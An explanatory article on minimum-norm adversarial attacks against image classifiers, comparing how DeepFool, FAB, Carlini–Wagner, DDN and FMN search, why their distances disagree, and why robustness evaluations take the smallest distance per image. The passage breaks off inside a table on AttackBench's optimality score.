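# Disagreement among minimum-norm adversarial attacks, and taking the smallest result per image

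## The minimal adversarial distance and how attacks estimate it

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that a machine-learning model misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the model classifies correctly. An image's minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that makes a model misclassify it, and researchers use this distance as a measure of the model's robustness. The exact value is usually infeasible to compute for a modern neural network, so researchers estimate it with attacks, which are programs that search for small changes that cause misclassification. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest such change. Many minimum-norm attacks are in use, and they often return different distances for the same image and model.

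In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered one picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They moved its colour values up or down by .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. People cannot see the difference, but the classifier network GoogLeNet assigned the altered picture to another class.

Their explanation depends on the number of values in an image. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction that raises the sum, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum grows by εmn. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels holds 268,203 values. With ε = .007 and m = .01, the sum grows by almost 19, although no value has changed by more than .007. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks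 behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur in them.

A classifier of this kind computes a score for each class, called a logit, and assigns the image the label with the highest logit. The softmax then rescales the logits into probabilities without changing their order. To decide how to change each pixel, an attack computes the gradient of some chosen quantity, such as the logit of the correct class, with respect to the input. This gradient gives the rate at which the quantity changes when each pixel value changes slightly. Training uses the same calculus to adjust the network's weights, while an attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Computing the gradient requires full access to the model, which evaluators normally grant the attacker on the principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its workings secret.

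### Measuring the size of a change

The original image is x, a list of d numbers, and the change is δ, so the altered image is x + δ. Four measures of the size of δ are common. The table gives all four for two changes to a four-pixel image.

| Norm | What it measures | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many entries differ from zero | 2 | 4 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute values | 0.7 | 0.8 |
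| ℓ2 | ordinary Euclidean length | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute value | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The left-hand change is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A distance can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known, and distances in different norms cannot be compared. For example, changing every value of a 299-by-299 colour image by .007 gives a distance of .007 in ℓ∞ and about 3.6 in ℓ2.

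Conventions can differ even within one norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once in ℓ0 if any of its three colours has changed. An earlier attack counted each colour separately, so a pixel changed in all three colours measures 1 under the first convention and 3 under the second. They also concede that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the whole norm-based approach a highly limited way to represent real attackers. They defend it because a model that fails against small changes in these norms will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although a model that withstands such changes may still fail against realistic attackers.

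The altered image must also be a valid image. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, every entry of x + δ must stay in that range, so an attacker cannot brighten a pixel that is already white. Image files are a further restriction because they store only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to those levels, which slightly reduced quality, and noted that most earlier work had ignored this restriction.

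### The formal problem

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the task of a minimum-norm attack as follows, with f_c for the logit of class c and y for the true label:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over all δ

subject to argmax_c f_c(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

The minimal adversarial distance is the smallest attainable value of ‖δ‖ₚ, where p specifies the norm. It is zero for an image that the model already misclassifies. Some definitions, including the one in *AttackBench* (2024), by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, use the model's original prediction instead of y. The two versions agree on every image that the model initially classifies correctly. Any wrong class satisfies the condition. An attacker can still steer the search towards one chosen class, which is called a targeted run, and Scionis and colleagues accept the result even if the search ends in a different wrong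 class.

The minimal adversarial distance can be computed exactly for a linear classifier. Suppose a two-class model decides by the sign of 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The two-pixel image (1, 1) has a score of 2, and the weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4 away in ℓ2. The shortest change that reaches it is (−0.24, −0.32). In ℓ∞, the score is divided by 3 + 4 instead, so the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. Crossing the boundary takes a slightly larger change in either norm. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives these formulas and extends them to many classes. In a linear model with ten classes, at most nine flat boundaries surround each image, and the minimal distance is the distance to the nearest one.

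Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, which can't be reduced to a short list of flat pieces to check. Regions with a wrong label may lie in several directions from an image, at different distances. An attack that follows the gradient moves toward one of them and may stop at a local minimum, where no small step improves the result, even though a closer adversarial example exists elsewhere. This can't happen in a convex problem, where any local minimum is also the global one. But the search for a minimal change is non-convex, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes, and *Parseval Networks* (2017) says the same of the search within a fixed size limit. Carlini and Wagner call local minima the main problem with gradient descent, and start their search from several random points to lower the risk of getting stuck in one.

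The misclassification condition adds a difficulty of its own. A label does not drift as the pixels change; it stays put and then switches. Its gradient is zero on both sides of the switch and undefined at the switch itself, so it gives an attack no direction to follow. Attacks therefore minimise a substitute loss that varies smoothly with the image. A common choice is the difference of logits,

L(x + δ) = f_y(x + δ) − max_{c ≠ y} f_c(x + δ),

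which is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. If the correct class has a logit of 6.1 and the runner-up 4.8, the loss is 1.3. A change that brings them to 5.5 and 5.2 leaves the label as it was but cuts the loss to 0.3, and the attack can tell that it is getting somewhere.

The choice of substitute affects the distance an attack finds. Carlini and Wagner tried seven substitutes on 1,000 test cases and report a factor of three in quality between the best and the worst. Two attacks can therefore find different distances for the same image even if they search in the same way.

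### Why a weak attack flatters the model

Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance, however it found its change. If x + δ is a valid image and the model misclassifies it, the minimal adversarial distance is at most ‖δ‖ₚ, because that distance is the size of the smallest such change. Anyone can check the bound by running the model on x + δ and computing ‖δ‖ₚ.

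A failed attack does not establish a lower bound on the minimal distance. If an attack finds no adversarial example closer than 0.5, there may be none, or the attack may have missed it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no smaller change works. Carlini and Wagner describe this approach as sound but substantially harder, and as of 2016 every attempt at it had relied on approximations. Random testing is no substitute for a proof. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials.

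An attack's error can therefore only make the distance too large, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured one network, trained on the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with two attacks. Their own, DeepFool, changed the images by 2.3% of their length on average. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, gave 12%. Part of that gap arises because they used the same step size for every image in the single-step method, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. When they trained the network further on adversarial examples and measured it after each round, the single-step method exaggerated the improvement. It also showed a gain in robustness after the first round, when the network had become less robust.

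Through gradient masking, a defence can also make gradients useless to an attack, so that it fails even though the small adversarial changes still exist.

### Fixed budgets and the search over them

Many attacks do not look for the smallest change at all. A fixed-budget attack receives a size limit ε, the budget, and searches for any change within it that fools the model:

minimise L(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d

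The best-known fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds the limit. A fixed-budget attack has an easier task than a minimum-norm attack, but its result for each image is only success or failure at one value of ε, whereas a minimum-norm attack gives a distance that determines success or failure at every ε. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, divide earlier attacks into these two types. The division is not sharp, since Pintor, Roli and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, build a minimum-norm attack from projected gradient steps by letting the limit grow and shrink during the run.

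Another way to estimate the minimal distance is to run an unmodified fixed-budget attack at different budgets. Cinà and colleagues do this to compare fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on one scale. They start at a budget of 100 in ℓ0, 10 in ℓ1, 1 in ℓ2 or 1/255 in ℓ∞. They halve the budget if the attack succeeds and double it if it fails, until they have one budget that fails and one that succeeds. They then bisect the interval between the two, using at most 10 search steps in total. For example, if an ℓ2 attack succeeds at 1 and 0.5 but fails at 0.25, the remaining seven steps narrow the interval from a width of 0.25 to about 0.002.

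The attack can fail at 0.25 even when an adversarial example exists within that distance, and the search then never tests below 0.25 again. The distance it returns is still an upper bound on the minimal distance, but it may be loose.

It also divides the available computation, which is usually measured in queries. A query is one forward pass through the model, which produces the logits, or one backward pass, which produces a gradient. An attack that makes one of each per iteration uses 2,000 queries in 1,000 iterations. Cinà and colleagues allow 2,000 queries per image, so an attack that needs ten runs has an average of 200 queries per run. They count queries rather than iterations because some attacks restart several times or tune their own parameters, using many passes within what they report as one iteration.

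### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Distances for single images add up to a verdict on a model through its robust accuracy, the share of images that it still classifies correctly when the attacker may make any change of size up to ε. Writing d(x) for the distance that an attack found on image x, and D for the set of test images, the estimate is

ρ(ε) = (number of images in D with d(x) > ε) / (number of images in D).

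Plotting this against ε gives the robustness curve. For five images with distances 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the curve starts at 80%, the model's accuracy without any attack, because the model already misclassifies the first image. It is 60% at ε = 0.25 and 40% at ε = 0.5, and it reaches zero at ε = 0.9. If a weaker attack returns 0.55 rather than 0.3 for the third image, the same model appears to be 60% robust at ε = 0.5 instead of 40%.

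Because each d(x) is an upper bound, the measured curve lies on or above the true one at every ε. In *New CleverHans Feature*, Goodfellow (2018) makes the equivalent point that the error rate under attack is a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. A high curve can result from a strong defence or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues observe that an evaluator cannot distinguish the two from robust accuracy alone.

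Papers used to report one number, either the median distance or the robust accuracy at a single budget. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) argued for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget instead. Curves are most useful when they cross, because one model is then more robust at small budgets and another at large ones. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by robust accuracy in ℓ2 and then varied the budget, 17 of them moved by at least five places. However, a curve needs a distance for every image, and errors in those distances make the curve inaccurate.

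Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show a photograph of a whale that a classifier labels "turtle" after either of two attacks. DeepFool's change to the image is hardly perceptible, and the fast gradient sign method's is larger. Both changes are valid, so the size of each is an upper bound on the image's minimal adversarial distance, which is unknown. When two attacks return different distances for one image, the smaller is the tighter bound.

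## How the main attacks search and why they stop at different points

A minimum-norm attack has to change the model's label while keeping the change to the image small. These aims conflict because steps toward a different label usually make the change to the image larger. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* sorts existing attacks by how they handle this conflict. Some estimate where the decision boundary lies and move onto it or along it. Others add the size of the change to a misclassification loss and minimise the sum. The newest attacks set a size, look for the most damaging change of that size, and then adjust the size.

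A model with only two inputs, u and v, is enough to make these methods disagree. Let the image be the point (0, 0). The margin to a wrong class is the difference of logits taken against that class alone, so it is zero on the boundary between the two. Suppose there are two wrong classes, with these margins:

class 1: 1 − u

class 2: 1.6 − 2v

Class 2 is closer to the image than class 1, even though its margin there is larger (1.6 versus 1), because that margin shrinks twice as fast. It reaches zero at v = 0.8, while the margin to class 1 reaches zero at u = 1. The minimal adversarial distance in ℓ2 is therefore 0.8.

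An attack that follows the smallest margin moves right. The margin to class 1 remains the smaller one all the way, and the attack stops at (1, 0), a distance of 1.0. An attack that divides each margin by the length of its gradient compares 1/1 with 1.6/2, moves up instead, and stops at 0.8. (The example ignores the pixel range and counts a point on the boundary as misclassified.)

### DeepFool

DeepFool follows the rule with the division. At the current point x_k, it computes the margin m_c and the gradient ∇m_c for each wrong class c. If the margin were linear, the boundary with class c would lie |m_c| / ‖∇m_c‖₂ away. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest estimate and steps to where that boundary should be:

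x_{k+1} = x_k − (m_c / ‖∇m_c‖₂²) ∇m_c

It then recomputes all the margins and gradients at the new point, and repeats until the label changes. The steps often end exactly on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the total change by 1.02 to cross it. As in the linear case, the divisor depends on the norm, so the class that looks nearest can depend on the norm too.

Each DeepFool step needs a gradient for every class under consideration. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) counts one backward pass per class, which adds up to a lot of computation on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. The CleverHans library's version of DeepFool lets the user set how many classes to test, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). DeepFool never steps towards a class that this setting leaves out, so two runs that differ only in the setting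 can return different distances.

Suppose we add curvature to the second margin in the example, making it 1.6 − 2v + v². This equals 0.6 + (1 − v)², which never falls below 0.6, so no change to the image can reach class 2. But the margin's value and slope at the image are unchanged, so DeepFool again estimates a distance of 0.8 and steps to (0, 0.8).

There the margin to class 2 is still 0.64, but its slope has dropped to 0.4, so the estimated distance is 1.6. Class 1 is only 1.0 away, so DeepFool turns right and ends at (1, 0.8), which is √1.64, or about 1.28, from the starting point. The attack that follows the smallest margin goes straight to (1, 0) as before and returns 1.0, which is now the true minimum.

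So each rule is exact on one model and gives too long a perturbation on the other, though neither has a bug or a badly chosen setting. DeepFool's perturbation is too long because it keeps the step of 0.8 towards class 2, which contributed nothing. Each step starts from the current point, and the rule never refers back to the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and don't guarantee that it finds the smallest change, although they believe its results are good approximations.

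### FAB and the Brendel–Bethge attack

FAB, the attack that Croce and Hein introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, adds the missing reference to the original image. It estimates the boundaries as DeepFool does and picks the nearest. It then finds two points on that estimated boundary: P(x_k), the one closest to the current point, and P(x₀), the one closest to the original image x₀. The next point is a weighted average of the two:

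x_{k+1} = (1 − α) P(x_k) + α P(x₀)

The weight α is d_k / (d_k + d₀), up to a fixed cap, where d_k and d₀ are the distances from the current point and from the original image to the estimated boundary. When the current point is close to the boundary, α is small and FAB stays near that point. Croce and Hein justify this by noting that the linear estimate is valid only near the point where the attack computed it. They also lengthen both steps slightly to help the attack cross the boundary.

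When the model misclassifies the new point, FAB records it if it is the closest so far, moves 10% of the way back towards the original image, and continues from there. After the last iteration, it tries three more times to move the best result closer to the original along the straight line between them.

On the bent model, FAB makes the same mistaken first step as DeepFool, to (0, 0.8). With α capped at 0.1 and no lengthening, its second step ends at (1, 0.72) instead of (1, 0.8). Each later iteration cuts the useless v part by about 18%, and after eleven iterations the distance is 1.007. Croce and Hein tested the averaging and the move back towards the original separately, on a network for MNIST (handwritten digits) trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The averaging alone improved on DeepFool. With the same number of restarts, the move back worked less well without the averaging than with it.

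FAB can only shorten the path to a boundary it has found, however, so it can still end at a local minimum.

The Brendel–Bethge attack also moves along the boundary towards the original image, but it starts on the far side, from an image that the model already assigns to a wrong class. Pintor and colleagues used a randomly chosen image from another class. Each iteration solves a small constrained optimisation problem (a second-order cone programme), which makes the iterations slow. The starting image determines which part of the boundary the attack reaches first.

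### Carlini–Wagner and the weight on the loss

Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack turns the two aims into one sum. In its untargeted form it looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(L(x + δ), 0),

where L is the difference of logits, which equals the smallest margin. The constant c sets how much misclassification counts against distance. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains for the targeted form, the second term is zero once the label has changed, and the attack then minimises the distance alone.

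Whether the attack succeeds depends on c. On the way to class 1 in the example, the sum is u² + c(1 − u), which is lowest at u = c/2. With c = 1, the attack stops at u = 0.5 and the label stays the same. Reaching the boundary requires c = 2. On the way to class 2, with the straight margin, the sum is v² + c(1.6 − 2v), and c = 0.8 is enough to reach the boundary.

At c = 1 the lowest possible sum is therefore 0.64, at (0, 0.8). An untargeted run that starts from the image instead follows the smallest margin to (0.5, 0), where the sum is 0.75 and every small step increases it. The attack then raises c until the label changes, and reports a distance of 1.0.

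No single c suits every image, so Carlini–Wagner repeats the whole optimisation with different values chosen by binary search, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 iterations for each. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, with higher values occurring more often on networks trained to resist attacks.

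A c that is too large also does harm, because the first steps then reduce the loss as fast as possible regardless of distance, and the run can end near a worse part of the boundary. Carlini and Wagner use the smallest c that succeeds. Its result was within 5% of the result at the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

The weight c is also why the choice of loss matters so much to this attack. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, depends on the logarithm of a class's predicted probability. When a model is very confident, a small change to the image barely changes that probability. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. The logits change at a nearly constant rate along the same path, so one c can balance the two terms throughout.

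Later penalty attacks adjust the weight during a single run instead of restarting for each value. PDGD, by Matyasko and Chau, raises the weight on the loss while the model classifies the image correctly and lowers it once the model misclassifies it, in the same iterations that update the image. Its companion PDPGD, for norms whose gradients are hard to use, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then shrinks the change to the image by a formula specific to the norm. For ℓ1, the formula moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, (0.3, 0.05, −0.4) becomes (0.2, 0, −0.3). For ℓ0, the formula sets entries whose magnitude is below a cutoff to zero and keeps the rest.

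ALMA, from *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), also updates the weight and the image together. It smooths the weight with a moving average and adapts its step size to the distance measure. Besides ℓ1 and ℓ2, it can minimise measures designed to track how people perceive colour or structure.

### DDN and FMN

DDN does without the weight. Rony and colleagues separate the direction of the change from its length, and update each by its own rule:

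δ_k = δ_{k−1} + α ∇J / ‖∇J‖₂

ε_k = (1 − γ) ε_{k−1} if the model misclassified x_{k−1}, and (1 + γ) ε_{k−1} if it did not

x_k = clip(x₀ + ε_k δ_k / ‖δ_k‖₂)

J is the cross-entropy of the correct class, which the attack is designed to increase. Dividing the gradient by its length makes every step size α, however flat or steep the loss is. This removes the difficulty that cross-entropy causes for Carlini–Wagner. The third rule rescales the change to length ε_k and clips the pixels to their range.

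DDN starts with a perturbation length of 1. With γ = 0.05, the length grows to 1.05 after the first check, because the model still classifies the original image correctly. If the model misclassifies the next point, the length falls to 0.9975. One success and one failure together multiply the length by 1 − γ², so it slowly shrinks as the search moves back and forth across the boundary. DDN returns the closest misclassified point it found.

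In the example, this rule stops near (0.18, 0.8), at a distance of 0.82. Cross-entropy can be written as log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂)), so both wrong classes affect its gradient. At the image, the pull to the right is proportional to e⁻¹ × 1 ≈ 0.37 and the upward pull to e⁻¹·⁶ × 2 ≈ 0.40, so the first step goes diagonally, at about 48 degrees. The direction turns towards class 2 as class 2's margin shrinks, but class 1 still has a small effect. The direction stops turning when the gradient and the change line up. On the bent model, this happens near (1, 0.45), at a distance of 1.10.

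Rony and colleagues describe DDN as ending where the sphere of radius ε touches the decision boundary. This is right when only one wrong class matters. When two matter, the gradient of cross-entropy is not perpendicular to either boundary, so DDN can settle slightly to one side of the nearest point.

FMN extends DDN's separate handling of a change's size and direction to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. DDN's rescaling doesn't work in ℓ0, because multiplying a change by a constant doesn't alter the number of changed entries. FMN therefore treats ε as an upper limit. It takes a gradient step of fixed ℓ2 length and reduces the change only if it exceeds the limit. In ℓ0, it does this by keeping the ε largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

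DDN also needs a starting value for the length, while FMN estimates one. Until it finds its first adversarial example, it sets

ε_k = ‖δ_{k−1}‖_p + L(x_{k−1}) / ‖∇L(x_{k−1})‖_q,

where q is the norm that goes with p in DeepFool's distance formula (2 for ℓ2, 1 for ℓ∞). After that, it raises and lowers the limit by a factor of 1 ± γ_k, as DDN does, except that after a success it never leaves the limit above the best distance so far. The value of γ_k shrinks over the run, and so does the step size.

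The fraction in this formula is DeepFool's estimate of the distance to a boundary. But FMN uses the difference of logits as its loss, so it picks the class with the smallest margin before it divides. In the example it estimates a radius of 1, moves right and returns 1.0 on both models. Pintor and colleagues chose this loss because saturation affects it less than it affects cross-entropy, which helps on a very confident model. But on the model with the straight margins, this loss makes FMN miss the closer class that DDN finds.

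| Search rule | Distance, straight second margin | Distance, bent second margin |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Smallest margin (untargeted Carlini–Wagner, FMN) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| FAB, after 11 iterations | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| DDN, small steps and many iterations | 0.82 | 1.10 |

FAB comes out best here, but two hand-made models cannot rank attacks. They only show that the order can change when one margin bends.

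σ-zero is an attack for ℓ0 only. According to Cinà and colleagues, it normalises the gradient and changes its step size as it runs, like DDN and FMN. An ℓ0 attack cannot simply follow the gradient of its own distance, because almost every small step leaves the number of changed pixels the same.

### Where the disagreement comes from

The largest gaps in the example come from the choice of target class. DeepFool and FAB choose the class with the smallest estimated distance, FMN and untargeted Carlini–Wagner choose the one with the smallest margin, and in DDN the target results from the cross-entropy loss, which depends on all the classes. These choices use only values and slopes at the current point, so they cannot account for a margin that flattens out further on.

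The loss affects the direction in which an attack moves even when the target is the same, as DDN's 0.82 shows. It also determines how the scale of the logits affects the attack. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any predicted label, so the same images remain adversarial. Croce and Hein prove that FAB returns the same result after such a rescaling, whereas the gradient of cross-entropy changes.

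Attacks also start in different places. DeepFool, DDN and the first run of FAB start at the original image, while Brendel–Bethge starts at a misclassified image. FMN can start at either. If it starts at a misclassified image, it first runs a ten-step binary search along the line to the original to get close to the boundary.

Step sizes limit how finely an attack can search. To bring its length down from 1 to 0.25, DDN needs 28 successes in a row with γ = 0.05 and 138 with γ = 0.01, but the larger value makes coarser jumps around the boundary. A schedule that begins with large steps and ends with small ones avoids having to choose. FMN uses a cosine curve for this:

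γ_k = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

which falls from γ₀ at the start to γ_K at the last iteration K. Cinà and colleagues observe that nearly all the best-ranked attacks in their benchmark normalise the gradient, and that none of the attacks in first place uses a fixed step size. These attacks differ in other ways as well, so the observation does not isolate the effect of the schedule.

The pixel range (the "box") matters when a step would push a pixel past black or white. Suppose an image has two pixels, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5, and a single margin of 1.7 − u − v. The nearest boundary point is (1.05, 0.65), which isn't a valid image because a pixel can't exceed 1. Clipping it gives (1, 0.65), where the margin is still 0.05, so the attack hasn't succeeded yet. FAB solves for the nearest boundary point inside the range and reaches (1, 0.7) in one step. DeepFool's published algorithm has no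 step for handling the range. Matyasko and Chau also say that it ignores the range, but Croce and Hein describe it as clipping, so results reported for DeepFool may depend on the version used.

Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values between 0 and 1 with a change of variable. They write each pixel as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimise w. The same small step in w moves a mid-grey pixel about 25 times as far as one at 0.99. They also tried clipping after every step, which can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, and clipping inside the loss, which can leave a pixel stuck where its gradient is zero. With their best loss and the easiest target class, the average ℓ2 distances on MNIST were 1.94 for the change of variable, 1.95 for clipping after each step and 2.18 for clipping inside the loss. They found much larger differences between losses.

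Attacks also run for different numbers of steps. DeepFool stops at its first success, whereas DDN, FMN and PDGD use all their iterations and keep improving on what they found. Carlini and Wagner report that their optimiser came within 5% of its optimum after 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases; the rest needed longer. Under a query budget, the number of steps also depends on the code. Cinà and colleagues found versions of FAB and Carlini–Wagner that compute the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do. If each iteration also makes one forward pass, a budget of 2,000 queries allows 666 iterations instead of 1,000.

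### What targeted runs and restarts can fix

Targeted runs avoid having to choose a wrong class by trying each one. In the example, a run towards class 1 returns 1.0 on both models. A run towards class 2 returns 0.8 on the model with straight margins and fails on the bent one. The smaller result is exactly right on both models. A targeted run also removes the competition between wrong classes if its loss compares the correct class only with the target class.

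Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a substitute for running a targeted attack on every incorrect class and keeping the closest result. It needs less computation but is often less accurate. The full set takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet, where they sampled 100 classes instead. DeepFool has no targeted mode. FAB and the fixed-budget attack APGD each have a variant that targets several candidate classes in turn and keeps the best result.

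Restarts change the starting point, which can also change the class an attack moves toward. If the attack that follows the smallest margin starts from (0, 0.4) instead of the image, the margins are 1 and 0.8, so it moves up and finds the distance of 0.8. If DeepFool starts from (0.5, 0) on the bent model, class 1 looks nearer, so it ends at (1, 0), a distance of 1.0 from the image.

A random start lands in a useful place only by chance. Carlini and Wagner draw starting points uniformly from a ball around the image, with the best distance so far as its radius. In the example, this ball is a disc of radius 1, and class 2 has the smaller margin in about a third of it. Five random starts would include at least one point in that third about 87% of the time. An image has thousands of dimensions, though, and the useful region may not take up a similar share of the ball. FAB draws its starting points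 closer to the image, at half the best distance so far, so the same number of restarts searches a different region in each attack.

Neither remedy changes the step schedule or the handling of the pixel range, and restarts don't change the loss either. If γ is too coarse for an image, it is too coarse in every restart and for every target class. Both remedies also split the query budget among several runs. With nine targeted runs sharing 2,000 queries, each gets about 111 iterations, which may be too few for an attack to settle near the boundary, even when it targets the right class.

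## What taking the smallest result per image does and does not guarantee

On the two-input models with the straight and the bent margin, FMN found distances of 1.00 and 1.00, and DeepFool found 0.80 and 1.28. The true distances are 0.80 and 1.00. Neither attack is right on both models, but the smaller of the two results is right each time. Evaluators who run a pool of attacks hope for the same effect on real images. For each image they keep the per-sample minimum,

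d_pool(x) = min d_a(x) over all attacks a in the pool,

where d_a(x) is the distance that attack a found, or infinity if it found no adversarial example.

Every valid distance is an upper bound on the minimal adversarial distance, so the smallest of them is too, however many attacks the pool contains.

Adding an attack can't make this bound worse as long as its results are valid, though a weak attack wastes queries. On each image, the new attack either finds a smaller perturbation, which becomes the new minimum, or leaves the minimum unchanged. So the per-sample minimum never rises as the pool grows, and neither does the empirical frontier, which is the robustness curve drawn from it.

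### Three attacks on four images

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and three attacks find these distances:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Attack B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.6625 | 0.525 |
| Attack C | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.725 |
| Per-sample minimum | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.5625 | 0.525 |

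Attack A has the best mean, but it is still about 16% above the pool's. B has the smallest distance on two images, more than either of the others. C has the worst mean and median, yet it is the only attack that gets below 1.00 on image 4. Without C, the pool's mean would rise from 0.5625 to 0.5875. An attack improves a pool only on the images where it beats every other attack, so its own average is a poor guide to what it would add.

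The median can hide this kind of improvement. B's median equals the pool's, although B's distance is 0.10 too large on image 1 and 0.30 too large on image 4. With four images, the median depends only on the middle two values.

The frontier can also be lower than the lowest of the attacks' separate curves, although the two coincide in this table. If one attack finds distances of 0.2 and 0.6 on two images and another finds 0.6 and 0.2, each attack alone leaves one image robust at a budget of 0.4, so both curves are at 50%. The per-sample minimum is 0.2 on both images, so the frontier is at zero. An evaluator therefore needs each attack's distance for every image, not just the published curves. Cinà and colleagues store each distance under a hash computed from the image's contents to match results from separate runs.

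### Why an average misleads

Averaging the three attacks' results on image 4 gives 1.03, even though one of them found an adversarial example at 0.90. Adding a weak attack also makes the average worse. If a fourth attack finds an adversarial example only at 3.00 on this image, the average rises to about 1.53 and the model looks more robust, while the minimum stays at 0.90.

Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects to averages of this kind. DeepSec is a platform for comparing attacks and defences, and its creators marked a defence called NAT as the best on CIFAR-10 because it had the highest average security across all attacks. According to Carlini, NAT had been less accurate under actual attacks than a defence by Madry and colleagues, for every distance measure. He argues that security differs from ordinary fault tolerance because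 it requires a worst-case analysis. An attacker can use whichever attack works best, so the failures of the others don't protect the model.

DeepSec also averaged over norms, which doesn't match how any attacker would choose an attack. Carlini explains that a robustness of 60% would then mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (ℓ∞ with a probability of 50%, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%) and then picking a random attack for that norm.

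Each norm needs its own minimum, because distances in different norms are not comparable. An attack designed for one norm can still contribute to another norm's minimum if the evaluator remeasures its adversarial examples in that second norm. The remeasured distance is a valid upper bound on the smallest adversarial perturbation in the second norm, though probably a loose one.

Some other faults Carlini lists would also affect a per-image minimum. DeepSec built adversarial examples against undefended models and then tested them on the defended ones. Any that worked were valid, but attacking a defended model directly can find smaller changes. DeepSec also computed one attack's success rate on 134 images and another's on 1,000, whereas a per-image minimum requires running every attack on the same images.

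Taking the smallest result per image would prevent the anomaly in DeepSec's results, where an attacker on MNIST succeeded less often with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. Any change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6, so an accuracy curve drawn from one distance per image can only fall or stay level as the budget grows.

### The optimality score

Cinà and colleagues use the frontier to grade individual attacks in their benchmark, AttackBench. Their optimality score, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index, compares areas under robustness curves.

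With n test images, each correctly classified image adds 1/n to the height of the curve until the budget reaches the distance found for that image, so it adds 1/n times that distance to the area under the curve. The total area is therefore the mean distance, counting misclassified images as zero.

Cinà and colleagues measure the area only up to ε0, the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. A longer strip counts as having length ε0, so

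area under a's curve = (1/n) Σ min(d_a(x), ε0).

An attack that found nothing within ε0 would leave the curve flat at the model's clean accuracy ρ, its accuracy on unaltered images. The area would then be a full rectangle, ρ·ε0. The score is the part of this rectangle that the attack removes, divided by the part that the whole pool removes:

score(a) = (ρ·ε0 − area under a's curve) / (ρ·ε0 − area under the frontier)

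Writing the areas as sums of strips gives an equivalent form,

score(a) = Σ max(ε0 − d_a(x), 0) / Σ (ε0 − d_pool(x)),

where both sums run over the correctly classified images. In the example, ρ is 1 and ε0 is 0.90. The table below shows how much each strip falls short of ε0.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
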